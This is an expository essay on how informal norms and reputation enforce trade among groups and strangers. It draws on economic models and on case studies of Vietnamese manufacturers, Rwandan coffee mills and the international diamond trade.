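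This kind of policing handles mistakes better than retaliation does. If a shipment is lost at sea and the buyer suspects theft, retaliation cuts off a hundred people who had nothing to do with it, and they may retaliate in turn. When each group disciplines its own members, the dispute involves only one trader, whose neighbours are also better placed to find out what happened.

This arrangement makes separate groups an asset if they are well organised. Two tightly knit communities that know almost nothing about each other can trade safely, while the same people mixed together without group ties might not. The hardest newcomers to fit in are then those who belong to no group, since nobody at home will answer for them.

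Outsiders must also be able to tell which group an offender comes from, but subjects in Kampala who looked at pictures of other subjects identified their ethnic group correctly only about half the time. And a group will discipline a member for cheating outsiders only if it values its relations with them. Punishers in Kampala were less willing to act in mixed threesomes, but they had no relationship between groups to protect, so that result is little evidence for or against Fearon and Laitin's argument. Miguel and Gugerty also leave out this kind of discipline, by assuming that the groups in a village do not bargain with each other.

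### Why closed networks persist

Groups that are good at policing their own members often exclude outsiders. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call this parochialism, and their examples include close-knit neighbourhoods, "old boy" networks and ethnically linked businesses. Jewish and Jain diamond dealers have traded through such networks. These networks lose good business by turning away outsiders, so their survival is puzzling.

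Bowles and Gintis (2000), in *Optimal Parochialism*, argue that members benefit from a closed network because informal contracts are easier to enforce within it. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *Persistent Parochialism*, add that this can work without a shared culture making members altruistic towards one another. The later anonymous coin game in Kampala fits that well. On Bowles and Gintis's account, a shared culture mainly changes how much people can know about those they deal with.

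In the worked example, suppose that opening the network would make each of the trader's five deals worth 10 percent more, but two of the five partners would then be outsiders who ignore boycotts. The trader would earn 5.5 a period instead of 5. But the threat of a boycott would be worth only 3.3 × 9 = 29.7, just under the 30 the trader could gain by cheating, so nobody could safely send the trader goods on credit. If access to credit is worth more than 0.5 a period, the members are better off keeping the network closed.

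If opening up made each deal worth at least about 11 percent more, the threat of a boycott by the three remaining boycotters would be enough, and the network could open without losing its credit. Closed networks should therefore last longest where outsiders have only a little more to offer. This explains why members exclude outsiders, but it doesn't show that exclusion is good for everyone. Outsiders also lose business, and members don't have to take that loss into account.

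### Can strangers prove their good faith in advance?

In *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, Leeson argues that people can change much of the cultural distance between them, which the discussion so far has treated as given. He counts ethnicity as fixed, but people can learn a language, convert to a religion, dress differently or adopt another town's way of doing business. He measures how alike two people are by scoring each trait from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (fully shared), multiplying each score by a weight for the trait's importance, and averaging the results. If two merchants share 60 percent of a language, no religion and the same style of dress, and the weights are 1 for language and religion and 0.5 for dress, their likeness is (0.6 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.37.

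Leeson argues that a stranger can use such changes to show good faith before any dealing takes place. In his model, an outsider wants to trade with a member of another group, who cannot tell whether the outsider is patient and honest or impatient and a cheat. The outsider first decides how far to adopt the member's customs, which costs c. An honest outsider can expect future trade worth r, while a cheat can expect a single gain of z, which is smaller than r. The member should then deal only with outsiders whose new customs cost more than z. A cheat will not adopt customs that cost more than the fraud would bring in, but an honest trader will, as long as c is less than r.

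In the worked example, z is 30 and r is 45. Suppose adopting the customs costs 31. An honest outsider then gains 14 from trade worth 45, while a cheat would lose 1. Nobody needs to know the outsider's past, so the method could work in a community of any size. Leeson calls the result efficient because every honest outsider gets to trade. But unless the new customs are useful for something else, the honest outsider spends more than two thirds of the gains from trade on proving their honesty.

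His medieval evidence comes from documents left by merchants who traded across Europe and beyond under the *lex mercatoria*, the commercial custom that merchants' own courts applied. An early fourteenth-century Florentine handbook advises merchants travelling to China to grow a long beard, hire interpreters and bring servants who speak Cumanic, a Turkic language. A ninth-century writer lists six languages that merchants spoke. Traders also adopted common weights, measures and forms of contract, married into foreign families and took citizenship in more than one country.

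These documents show that merchants adapted to the people they traded with, but not that adapting separated honest merchants from cheats. A beard takes almost no effort to grow, and a swindler needs to speak the customer's language as much as an honest merchant does. One writer, in 1288, praised the clothes and manners of the people of Milan, which is hardly evidence that foreigners adopted anyone's customs. Leeson presents the material as illustrative and notes that merchant guilds and other institutions also supported the trade.

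The evidence from precolonial Africa, which he uses in the later book chapter, fits the theory better. Newcomers who wanted to settle or trade among another people accepted local rules about land, took part in local religious practices and submitted to local leaders. These commitments take continuing time and effort, which would deter someone who planned to stay for a month, and the hosts can easily see whether a newcomer keeps them. But submitting to a local leader also lets that leader punish the newcomer later, so it is hard to tell how much of the newcomers' honesty came from the signal.

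Leeson concludes that there is little reason to blame social diversity, in itself, for slow economic development. The Kenyan schools suggest a limit to that conclusion. A signal is useful when people can refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't send it. Kenyan schools could suspend a child whose parents had not paid, but they could not permanently expel the child, so those parents had no need to prove themselves. Signalling helps people choose trading partners, but it helps much less when they share something from which they cannot exclude one another.

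### The stranger who needs only one fraud

Signalling also depends on frauds being fairly small. If a newcomer could gain 200 by cheating instead of 30, a custom would have to cost more than 200 to keep out cheats. No honest trader would pay more than 45, so no custom could separate honest traders from cheats. The assumption that r is larger than z excludes this case from Leeson's model.

A costly custom screens out the model's cheats because they are impatient for money, but it may not screen out a patient cheat. A newcomer with a d of 0.9 could spend 31 on the right customs, trade honestly for a while, and disappear when somebody offers a consignment worth 100. If that takes five periods, the fraud is worth 59 today, well above the 31 spent on customs, and the newcomer has earned an honest income in the meantime. Someone who meant to be honest could end up doing the same. The money spent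 on customs is gone by then, so even a patient trader would give up only future trade worth 45 by taking the 100.

The hosts can protect themselves by never trusting a newcomer with more than the newcomer stands to lose. A merchant can safely rely on signals when sending consignments worth 30, but not when sending a whole fleet. Ordinary trade often allows such a limit, but restraint norms may not, because a person can endanger everyone without needing anyone to agree to a deal first.

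## Why do norms loosen when people can leave?

A trader who can do business elsewhere may cheat even if every partner hears about it, condemns it and stops trading. In the worked example, a boycott by all five partners costs the trader 5 a period, which has a present value of 45. If the trader can earn 2 a period in another port, that loss falls to 27, less than the 30 gained by cheating.

If the outside income is w, the partners can safely send goods worth up to 9 × (5 − w) on credit. Trade can therefore continue even when the trader has an exit option. If w is 2, the partners could still trust the trader with goods worth up to 27. They might respond by sending smaller consignments or asking for payment in advance, in which case an observer would see less credit rather than more cheating.

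Outside income has this effect only if it replaces the lost trade. If the trader could already do business in the other port while keeping all five partners, a boycott would still cost 5 a period. The timing of the new income also matters. If a cheat would need two periods to find other business, the loss rises from 27 to 30.4, just enough to keep the trader honest. Anything that makes new partners hard to find can therefore help to enforce a norm.

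### Credit among Vietnamese manufacturers

McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, surveyed 259 private and collective manufacturers in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City between 1995 and 1997. These firms had little except each other's goodwill to rely on, and 91 percent of the managers asked said the courts could not enforce a contract with a customer. McMillan and Woodruff measured a supplier's trust in a customer by the share of the bill that the customer paid after delivery. The average was 38 percent, but nearly half of the customers got no credit, and about a fifth got credit for the whole bill.

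Customers got less credit when they could easily buy elsewhere. If the supplier's main competitor was within a kilometre, the share paid after delivery was 13 percentage points lower, and each maker of similar goods within that distance lowered it by almost one more percentage point. Some managers also estimated how long a customer would need to find another supplier. Customers who were thought to need more than a week were more likely to get credit, although this result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

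A customer who defaults on one supplier can switch to another only if the other is willing to sell to defaulters. Suppliers who talked at least once a month with a customer's other suppliers gave that customer about 19 points more credit. Customers also got 20 points more if the supplier had first heard about them through other businesses. McMillan and Woodruff reasoned that if these contacts only helped suppliers judge new customers, the advantage would fade as the two firms got to know each other. The advantage lasted, which suggests that customers feared being blacklisted. Other suppliers can therefore strengthen enforcement if they also refuse to sell to defaulters, but weaken it if they sell to them.

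These comparisons don't prove that nearby rivals caused suppliers to give less credit. Firms that cluster together may differ from isolated ones in ways the survey missed. Also, a supplier who has already given a customer credit has more reason to ask around about them.

### An extra coffee mill in Rwanda

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, came closer to isolating the effect of an exit option. They surveyed Rwanda's coffee mills in 2012, when the country had about 350,000 small coffee farmers. Coffee cherries, the fruit of the coffee tree, start to rot within hours of picking, so farmers have to take them to a nearby mill or process them at home, which pays less.

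Mills and farmers also make each other promises that no court will enforce. Before the harvest, a mill may give a farmer loans or supplies, and the farmer is supposed to bring the cherries to that mill in return. At harvest, the farmer may accept part of the price and trust the mill to pay the rest, known as the second payment, after the season ends. Later in the year, the mill may lend the farmer money for expenses such as school fees.

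Simply comparing mills that have many competitors with mills that have few would be misleading because new mills might open where, for example, farmers are especially skilled or the existing mill is badly run. Macchiavello and Morjaria avoided this problem by using an engineering plan from the early 2000s. A team of engineers and agronomists had worked out what makes a good site for a mill, such as a spring a little way uphill and a road within a kilometre. Nobody used the plan at the time because the necessary map data did not exist.

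Macchiavello and Morjaria assembled the data and scored every square kilometre of the country for its suitability for a mill. They then compared mills that had equally suitable land within five kilometres but differed in how suitable the land was between five and ten kilometres away. Good sites in that outer ring attract competitors but should otherwise make little difference to the mill in the middle. That assumption would be wrong if good sites also came with better jobs or banks for farmers, but a 2019 survey found no sign of that.

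One more mill within ten kilometres lowered an index of informal practices by 0.28 standard deviations, a little over a quarter of the usual spread between mills. Loans and supplies before the harvest, second payments, and help later in the year all became less common.

Mills and farmers were both worse off. Mills received fewer cherries and at less predictable times, so they had too many workers on some days and too few on others. Their processing costs rose by about 7 percent per kilo, and the quality of the coffee fell. With another buyer available, the price farmers received rose by only about 1 percent, and their revenue from coffee fell by about 8 percent, though that fall is significant only at the 10 percent level. Many farmers had used the second payment to save. When they could no longer count on it, they processed more coffee at home to have something to sell later, even though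 this earned them about 140 francs per kilo of cherries, compared with about 200 at a mill.

Part of the explanation is that a farmer who has accepted a loan from one mill can sell the cherries to another. An extra mill on the farmer's side of the original one lowered the index by 0.34 standard deviations, but one on a different side, where the farmer was less likely to sell, still lowered it by 0.22. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute this to lost profits. A mill that loses some of its farmers earns less and is more likely to close, so the remaining farmers have less reason to keep their promises to it.

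The trader's honesty is just as sensitive to this. If there is a 5 percent chance each period that the whole market will close, the trader's d falls from 0.9 to 0.855, and the trader would lose only 29.5 by losing all five partners. The trader then keeps the consignment even with nowhere else to go. Members who leave can therefore weaken the order for those who stay.

Macchiavello and Morjaria warn that their results don't show that farmers would be better off with a single mill. The average mill in their study had about six competitors, and another competitor seemed to have less effect where there were fewer than four. They also cite Fisman and Raturi (2004), who found that suppliers with monopoly power in five African countries gave less credit, which conflicts with the Vietnamese result. Macchiavello and Morjaria suggest that suppliers may compete by offering credit when only the customer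 can default. In Rwanda, the mill and the farmer can each cheat the other at different points in the season, so the damage competition does to trust may matter more.

### When leaving makes it easier for others to leave

Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, models a society in which how good the outside option is depends on how many people use it. Some people live by exchanging favours with one partner they know well, each expecting the other to return a favour later. Everyone else uses money in an anonymous market, where they have to search for someone who has what they want. Anyone who fails to return a favour loses the partner and has to use the market instead.

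The penalty for cheating therefore depends on how well the market works. Suppose half of the people in it are buyers with money and half are sellers. In each round, a buyer's chance of meeting a suitable seller is then

1 − e^(−μ/2),

where μ is the share of the population that uses the market. The chance is 39 percent if everyone uses it, 22 percent if half do and only 5 percent if one person in ten does. When the market is nearly empty, a cheat faces a long search, so partners will go to a lot of trouble for each other. When it is busy, losing a partner hardly matters, and people stop doing costly favours.

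Each way of trading thus weakens the other as it grows. Kranton supposes that older people gradually die and that young people choose whichever way worked better in the previous period. Eventually everyone trades in the same way. The market takes over if it begins above a critical size, because people can no longer enforce favours, and disappears if it begins below that size.

When a market competes with an exchange of favours, the one that survives may be the worse of the two. A market suits people who want many different things, since a partner can supply only one. Favours suit people whose partner usually has what they need, because nobody has to search. But for a range of tastes, a market that starts out too large can displace favours even though the society would do better with them. For other tastes, favours can keep out a market that would have served everyone better.

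Kranton illustrates a market taking over with the !Kung of the Kalahari, as John Yellen described them in 1990. !Kung hunters shared the meat from large kills and could expect a share of others' kills in return. Their huts faced the centre of the village, so neighbours could see what everyone had to eat. When the government of Botswana encouraged trade with the !Kung, they began to hoard goods instead of relying on gifts. Their huts no longer faced inwards, and they moved their hearths indoors.

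This suggests that an exit option can also make breaches harder to detect, because people who no longer need their neighbours can risk hiding things from them. But it is hard to say how much of the change came from a weaker penalty for not sharing, because the !Kung also took up farming and could buy goods that no neighbour could have given them.

### Newcomers with no record to lose

The threat of losing a partner is weakest when a cheat can immediately find a new one who doesn't know about the cheating. Someone new to a city or country may have no record there. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, suggest that this problem is worst partway through economic development, when people have left villages where everyone knew them but reliable credit records do not yet exist.

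New partners can restore the threat by trading only tiny amounts at first. Suppose everyone does this with strangers for the first T periods. A trader who cheats and starts again then loses 5 a period for T periods, a loss worth 45 × (1 − 0.9^T) today. That is 29.3 for ten periods and 30.9 for eleven, so the trader stays honest if the probation lasts at least eleven periods.

Probation for new partners is hard to sustain because two honest people who have just met would both gain by skipping it, as long as everyone else still requires it. If every pair skips it, a cheat can start again at full trade with someone new and lose nothing. Expensive customs at the start of a relationship, such as engagement rings or lavish business dinners, could also deter people from cheating and starting again, but any one couple or pair of firms would be better off skipping those too.

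Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, found that the presence of short-sighted people can solve this problem. In their model, people meet at random, know nothing about each other's past and decide after each deal whether to continue. Some care only about the present and cheat at the first opportunity. Because a stranger might be one of them, each pair has its own reason to start with a small deal, which exposes a short-sighted partner while little is at stake. If both are patient, they can then cooperate fully.

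This works only if enough of the strangers are impatient. In a simple version from the 2023 paper, where cheating a cooperative partner earns 50% more than cooperating, fewer than two thirds of the strangers can be patient. If more were, even a patient person would do better by cheating one stranger after another, because people trust newcomers with too much too soon when nearly all strangers seem trustworthy.

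Real lenders and suppliers also start small. Ghosh and Ray cite research by Aleem (1990) on moneylending in Pakistan, where lenders gave new clients "testing loans". Among the Vietnamese manufacturers, customers who had been buying for two years paid about 14 percentage points more of the bill after delivery than new customers did. This is consistent with suppliers testing their customers, though some of the difference may arise because relationships that went badly had already ended.

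Probation costs an honest newcomer as much as a returning cheat, because nobody can tell them apart. Eleven periods of very small trades take away 31 of the 45 that an honest newcomer would otherwise earn, the same amount as the costly customs that separated honest merchants from cheats in the example based on Leeson's model. Probation is hardest on people without savings. An honest newcomer who has to earn a living right away may give up as quickly as a cheat.

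Probation, like costly customs, does not stop a cheat who is willing to behave well until trusted with a much larger shipment. It also does not help when a single act can do all the damage, as when a developer releases a dangerous AI model for anyone to download.

### The case for letting people leave

Some communities keep members honest by making it hard to leave. Orthodox Jewish and Jain diamond dealers, for example, could lose family and religious ties along with their trade. Kinship groups can go further by punishing a defaulter's children, who did not borrow the money. This threat gives people a reason to repay even if they will not need another loan themselves. La Ferrara (2003) modelled the idea and tested it with household data from Ghana.

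A boycott can enforce a bad rule as easily as a good one. If the trader has nowhere else to go, the five partners can demand anything that costs the trader less than 5 a period, such as unpaid work or a share of the profits, and the trader is better off giving in. If the trader could earn 2 elsewhere, they can demand no more than 3. The outside income that lowers the largest safe consignment from 45 to 27 therefore also limits how badly the community can treat its members. It also helps a trader who is falsely accused, who would have 2 a period after exclusion instead of nothing.

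A community that exploits its members also weakens its own enforcement. If the partners take 2 a period from the trader, membership is worth only 3 a period, and the loss from exclusion falls to 27. The trader then has as much reason to steal the consignment as if there were business available in another port.

Exit also matters to people whom a community never admitted. Kranton draws on Diane Singerman's research in Cairo, where people relied on personal connections to get jobs, credit and subsidised laundry soap. People without connections often couldn't get them. Because so much was exchanged through connections, strangers found it harder to get anything, which gave everyone more reason to cultivate connections. A larger open market would have made those relationships harder to enforce, but it would also have let outsiders buy goods without connections.

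Rwandan farmers sometimes need protection from the mills. In the 2019 survey, a third of the farmers who reported second payments said a mill had failed to pay one. A farmer with only one mill within reach can do little about that except process the next harvest at home. If mills shared a blacklist of farmers who had broken their promises, those farmers could find it harder to sell elsewhere, but mills could also use the list against farmers who asked for a better price.

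Ideally, leaving would protect members of an abusive community without also protecting cheats. For that to work, new partners would need to know why someone had left. They would naturally ask members of the old community, but an abusive community can accuse anyone who leaves of cheating.

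## What happened to trust in the diamond trade?

Diamond dealers are a standard example of people who keep their word because they would lose too much by leaving the trade. Many newcomers from India joined the trade from the 1970s, and by 2017 Barak Richman, a legal scholar who had long studied it, was describing a breakdown of trust. This fits the claim that informal enforcement fails when communities grow and diversify, but a surge of bank lending shortly before the breakdown explains the timing better, since the newcomers had begun arriving decades earlier.

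Few goods are as tempting to steal as diamonds. A pound of them can be worth more than $30 million, according to a review by the economist Lee Benham for the Independent Institute. A thief can hide the stones and sell them abroad. Richman (2006) argues in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* that courts can therefore do little for a seller whose buyer disappears. One dealer told him that if someone owes you money and won't pay, "there's no real way to get it from him". Brokers, who carry other people's stones to possible buyers, may earn only 1 or 2 percent of a sale. At 1 percent, and with a d of 0.9 as in the worked example, a broker who could steal a parcel would need to expect commissions on at least 12 parcels of the same value each period for honesty to be more profitable than theft.

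Dealers could avoid the risk by insisting on cash, but few buyers had enough of it, for reasons Bernstein (1992) explains in *Opting Out of the Legal System*. The De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 percent of the world's rough (uncut) diamonds. Ten times a year it offered 150 to 200 chosen buyers boxes of these stones at a non-negotiable price, with full payment due within seven days. Cutting, polishing and selling the stones took three or four months, and shops made 30 to 40 percent of their sales in November and December. Sellers therefore often gave buyers 30 or 60 days to pay.

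### What a defaulter stood to lose

The New York Diamond Dealers Club is a bourse, a private trading hall with its own rules. It had about 2,000 members when Bernstein studied it. Members made a binding deal by saying "mazel and broche", a wish for luck and blessing. They had to bring disputes with each other to the club's elected arbitrators, and the club fined or expelled anyone who went to court instead.

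The arbitrators kept a case secret as long as the loser paid promptly. If the loser didn't pay within ten working days, the club hung up the loser's picture and notified the other bourses in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, which hung it up too. The federation had twenty bourses in 1992.

A dealer in Tel Aviv who had never met the debtor would then hear about the default. He didn't have to decide whether the debtor had a good excuse, because the arbitrators had already considered it. The secrecy of arbitration hid some misconduct from future partners, but it let a dealer who had lost a case save his reputation by paying. The arbitrators also punished false accusations. When one dealer wrongly accused another of stealing a stone, they ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

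The arbitrators could not recover anything from a dealer who had fled. Bernstein and Richman agree that the arbitrators' judgments worked because most dealers wanted to keep trading. Bernstein calls what each dealer stood to lose a "reputation bond". It equals the value of the boycott in the worked example, after subtracting any outside income.

Dealers close to retirement have little future trade to lose. In the worked example, a trader with ten periods left would gain 30 by keeping the consignment and lose only 29.3 in future trade, even if all five partners joined the boycott. Richman explains how family firms avoid this problem. Older dealers bring in younger relatives and eventually leave them the business, and other dealers judge the young by the family's name. Suppose a trader will retire after one more period and leave the name to two children, who will each do as much business as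 the parent did. If the parent values the children's income as much as their own, the parent would still gain 30 by cheating but would lose 85.5.

Most of the brokers and cutters had no family business to inherit. They came largely from ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities, and many hoped to stop working and study religious texts full time. Richman calls them "diamond-studded paupers". He argues that they stayed honest because only their own community could give them what they valued most, such as honours in the synagogue, places in good religious schools and desirable marriages for their children. Men usually studied for several years after marrying, so by the time anyone trusted them with diamonds, running off with the stones would have meant leaving a family behind. Benham says that a poor man carrying millions of dollars' worth of stones answered "Where would I go?" when Richman asked why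 he didn't just take them and go.

### The dealer who published the prices

In the early 1980s the New York club expelled Martin Rapaport, a member who published a weekly list of diamond prices. Such lists gave retailers a better idea of what their suppliers had paid, which reduced the suppliers' profits. Bernstein reports that the list was the real reason for the expulsion, though the official reason was that Rapaport had told the press that dealers would sell to the devil himself. The club also sued Rapaport for price-fixing and asked a Jewish court to bar him from the Jewish community until he stopped publishing.

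Rapaport kept publishing and challenged the expulsion in court. The two sides settled on undisclosed terms, and the club took him back. By 1992 he was one of its arbitrators, and dealers around the world used his list.

Bernstein's explanation is that Rapaport had not broken any contracts or left any debts unpaid. Dealers who shun a defaulter lose some business but protect themselves from being cheated. Shunning Rapaport would have meant giving up a reliable partner and a useful price list to protect other people's profit margins. Members of a community will be slow to punish behaviour they find useful, even if the community declares it a breach.

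The law may have helped Rapaport too. The club's lawsuit led the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, to investigate whether the club itself was restraining trade, though it later dropped the matter. A boycott that enforces a norm can look, legally, like competitors agreeing to shut someone out. Richman's *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* examines this conflict through this case and others. Rapaport's return therefore does not prove that other dealers wanted him back. His place among the arbitrators is better evidence, because the members elect them and, according to Richman, choose only people they hold in high esteem.

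The dispute also made it harder to punish real defaulters. The club feared more lawsuits and another federal investigation, so it began waiting for a court to confirm a judgment before expelling a member who ignored it, though it could still hang up the member's picture.

### From word of mouth to fax machines

Bernstein distinguishes two ways a trade can run on reputation. In the first, traders belong to a homogeneous group whose members live near each other, share a background, trade repeatedly and pass on news by word of mouth. In the second, information intermediaries, such as bourses, brokers and credit-rating firms, collect records of conduct and make them available to strangers. In 1992 she saw the diamond trade moving from the first to the second.

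By then, many of the world's bourses were in Asia. The World Federation was considering a shared database of arbitration judgments and a rule requiring every bourse to have a fax machine for sending credit information. Older dealers, who were used to trading with friends, opposed the change. They also stood to lose from it, because a newcomer who can quickly prove a good record is a more serious competitor than one who needs years to become known.

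New cutting centres had a strong reason to join this system. De Beers's selling arm, the Central Selling Organisation, backed the World Federation in telling newcomers that they would get a steady supply of rough diamonds only if they followed the trade's rules. They had to organise a bourse, set up arbitration and submit to the Federation's own arbitrators when somebody filed a claim against them. Even entrants with no reputation yet could therefore lose their supply of stones if they broke the rules.

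Gulati and Weidemaier (2017) ask in *Commerce Without Law* how far a monopolist such as De Beers can support enforcement outside the law. De Beers apparently made newcomers help pay for institutions that benefited every dealer but that no single dealer would have built. Because one very powerful company was helping, the diamond trade is weaker evidence than it first appears that a community can absorb strangers by relying on reputation alone.

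Once a bourse existed, its members had a reason to watch one another, as they would under a rule of group responsibility, because foreign dealers could go elsewhere if the bourse got a bad reputation. Foreign dealers took part in roughly a quarter to a half of the deals made on the New York club's premises. Members could also watch one another more easily than a distant federation could, because they already knew each other.

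Dealers still disagreed about what counted as honest, even when news traveled faster. Bernstein writes that a practice that seemed ethical to a thirty-year-old dealer might be abhorrent to a sixty-year-old. An Israeli dealer told her that members of the bourse formed small circles, each with its own standard of fair dealing, and traded mainly within them.

New techniques raised questions that no custom covered. When somebody sold a stone without disclosing a new treatment that hid its flaws, the arbitrators cancelled the sale but imposed only a very small fine, because a careful dealer would not yet have known to ask about the treatment. They intended to fine later offenders heavily, but they did not publish their reasons, so other dealers could easily have concluded that the practice was nearly acceptable.

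### Cutters who became dealers

The newcomers who changed the trade most were Palanpuri Jains, a religious minority from Palanpur in Gujarat, India. According to *From Farming to International Business* (Munshi, 2006), Palanpuri diamond merchants expanded to Bombay, Calcutta and Rangoon from the 1880s, and 20 to 25 families had settled in Antwerp by 1937. The Second World War and an Indian ban on importing rough stones then largely confined them to domestic trade until the early 1960s. When imports resumed, they had small stones cut cheaply in Gujarat. By the 2000s, India was polishing at least 85 percent of the world's diamonds by number and about 60 percent by value.

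The Palanpuris also brought strong norms. Like the Jewish dealers, they ran family firms with relatives in several cities, and their community could ostracise a cheat. Benham thinks they may be even more tightly knit than the Orthodox communities in matters such as marriage and diet. Their arrival therefore made the trade more diverse without bringing in people who could cheat and leave more easily. By 2006, Indian merchants made up 10 to 15 percent of the New York club's members, up from 2 percent in the late 1980s.

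In *Stateless Commerce* (2017), Richman writes that Jewish diamond merchants relied on authority and legal codes to deal with offenders, while Jain merchants relied on consensus, conciliation and rehabilitation. A Jain creditor might therefore have kept working with a debtor whom Jewish dealers expected everyone to shun.

The Kathiawaris, a caste of farmers from a dry region of Gujarat, had no such history in commerce. Many moved to the city of Surat to cut diamonds for Palanpuri exporters, and some became contractors who ran whole workshops. In the mid-1970s, more rough diamonds became available than the established firms could handle. Some Palanpuris gave their surplus stones on credit to contractors they trusted, or acted as guarantors for them with other suppliers. The first Kathiawari exporters then helped other Kathiawaris in the same way. By 1990, more than 60 percent of new Kathiawari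 exporters were farmers' sons.

In 2004 and 2005, Munshi surveyed nearly 800 diamond exporters in Bombay, including many Marwaris, members of an old trading community from Rajasthan. Suppliers appeared to trust newcomers about as much as established merchants.

| | Kathiawari | Marwari | Palanpuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners whose fathers were farmers | 53% | 2% | 3% |
| Rough stones bought on credit | 81% | 73% | 75% |
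| Average time before payment | 102 days | 98 days | 101 days |
| Rough purchases with a written agreement | 4% | 10% | 6% |

If Kathiawaris had defaulted more often than others, suppliers should have offered them less credit, given them less time or asked for more paperwork. The survey covers only firms that had survived, and some Kathiawaris may still have depended on a guarantor. Even so, it gives no sign that newcomers had damaged trust by then. (It also casts doubt on Richman's figure that over 95 percent of the members of India's gem and jewellery export council were Palanpuri. Munshi drew on the same council's list, and only a little over half of the surveyed firms from these three communities were.)

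Munshi attributes the Kathiawaris' success partly to their poor alternatives outside the diamond trade. Marwaris could move into many other businesses, but a Kathiawari who left the trade could expect to farm or perhaps to manage a workshop. People with poor alternatives have more reason to invest in the network they depend on. Almost none of the Kathiawaris who started firms in 1975 had married into a diamond family, but about 45 percent of those who started in 2000 had. Among Palanpuris, the share showed no clear trend. Kathiawari firms' exports also grew by about $240,000 a year more than Palanpuri firms' exports, after Munshi allowed for differences between individual firms.

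Newcomers to the diamond trade sometimes have no more freedom to cheat than established members. A farmer's son whose relatives all depend on diamonds may be safer to lend to than a merchant with three other businesses.

The communities remained fairly separate, however. When Kathiawari exporters introduced Munshi's team to other firms, 74 percent of those firms were also Kathiawari. Palanpuris sent the team to other Palanpuris 79 percent of the time. If news about defaults spread through the same contacts, much of it would have stayed within one community, though dealers may gossip more widely than they make introductions.

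### Did growth break the trust?

Richman (2008), in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, expected the diamond trade to come under strain. He wrote that networks based on familiarity "will fail when their expansions dilute the intimacy the members share", and he expected growing communities to find it harder to punish members who cheated outsiders. But he noted that dealers in Antwerp and New York had managed to trade across communities, and he thought people used to working without courts were well prepared for international business.

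In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman (2017) reports that trust among diamond merchants had eroded in recent years and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. In *Stateless Commerce*, he connects the decline with globalisation and the growing need to do business with strangers. On this account, even a small share of dishonest dealers can damage trust across the network.

The arrival of newcomers does not by itself explain the Indian evidence. The number of Kathiawari firms had been growing quickly since the mid-1980s, yet in 2004 and 2005 suppliers were still giving them more than three months to pay. Then, from October 2005, suppliers in Antwerp drastically cut credit to diamond firms, which Munshi blames on the banks.

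After India liberalised its financial system, the number of banks lending to its diamond industry rose from three to 59 in ten years, and the industry's outstanding loans reached almost $4 billion. Firms used the money to compete for rough diamonds, which pushed up the price. They then had trouble selling all the polished stones, and they paid their suppliers late or not at all. Munshi also argues that firms with access to bank credit had less to lose by breaking their promises to other dealers. Loans give dealers an exit option if they let them buy for cash after a boycott, and this weakens enforcement even if nobody new joins the market.

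Munshi does not establish how much each of these effects contributed. A dealer who has paid too much for stones may be unable to pay a supplier, however much they value their reputation. An ordinary boom and bust may therefore have caused some of the late payments without any weakening of the norm.

Bernstein describes an earlier credit boom, when the trade was still mostly Jewish. In the 1970s, banks gave diamond dealers cheap loans at the Israeli government's direction and accepted the diamonds as the only security. When prices began to fall in 1980, dealers defaulted and left the banks with a stockpile worth $1.5 billion. Easy credit can therefore cause a wave of defaults even without much cultural diversity.

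In 1992, Bernstein still found that dealers rarely broke contracts, so trust had evidently survived the banks' losses or recovered from them. If it did not recover as well after 2005, part of the reason may be that the trade had become larger and more diverse. Growth could slow a community's recovery of trust even when something else caused the loss.

Bank lending also brought in creditors from outside the dealers' network. Even-Zohar (2009), in *Playing Dangerous Games with Indian Diamond Banks*, reported that a lender had threatened to blacklist defaulting clients with De Beers's selling arm, a credit-rating firm and the world's diamond bourses. The lender was trying to use the dealers' own punishment against them. Some of the clients were among De Beers's chosen buyers, whom banks had long treated as especially good risks.

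Secrecy made it harder for banks to lend to diamond dealers. IDEX Online, a trade news site, described a firm that seemed willing to give up $215 million in financing to avoid a review by its bank, although the bank was not looking for illegal activity. Dealers had always hidden their suppliers and customers from competitors. They could still lend to one another because they knew each other's families and reputations, but most banks could not lend on that basis.

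In 2018 an Indian bank accused the jeweller Nirav Modi of an enormous fraud. The Indian magazine Open wrote that trust had been "in short supply" in recent years, and mentioned another trader whom a bank had taken to court over $8 million in unpaid loans. Both complaints came from banks, so they are poor evidence about whether dealers were still paying one another. The Modi case also came too late to explain the breakdown that Richman described a year earlier, though it may have made lenders more cautious.

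Dealers who had come to rely on bank loans were also vulnerable when banks left. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, reported that the Antwerp Diamond Bank was closing after its owner had failed for four years to find a buyer. Within days, the Indian press reported that Standard Chartered was reducing its lending to diamond firms. When many dealers lose their financing at once, honest ones may pay late too. Late payment is then weaker evidence of dishonesty, and a boycott of late payers punishes people who would have paid on time if they could.

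Meanwhile, De Beers was losing its power to discipline the trade. Its share of the world's rough diamonds fell from nearly all in the 1960s to 80 percent in the 1990s and about 65 percent by 2006, as mines in Russia, Australia and Canada began to sell directly. Dealers who could buy from those mines had less reason to fear exclusion by De Beers. The company had also shared some of its monopoly profits with its chosen buyers, which gave them more to lose by misbehaving, but by 2008 it had cut their number to about 100.

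De Beers had also started to bypass the dealers. It introduced its own branded diamonds in 2000 and formed a venture with the luxury group LVMH in 2001 to sell them in its own shops. Customers who trust a brand do not have to rely on trust among dealers.

Richman's two accounts of this change differ on whether De Beers's strategy or the breakdown of trust came first. In 2008 he suggested that new technology or competition from other mines might have led De Beers to sell under its own name, and he wrote that this strategy was replacing trust-based exchange. In *Stateless Commerce*, he wrote that the breakdown of trust pushed De Beers to take over more of the supply chain. The earlier account fits the dates better, because De Beers began its branding about five years before the credit squeeze in Antwerp.

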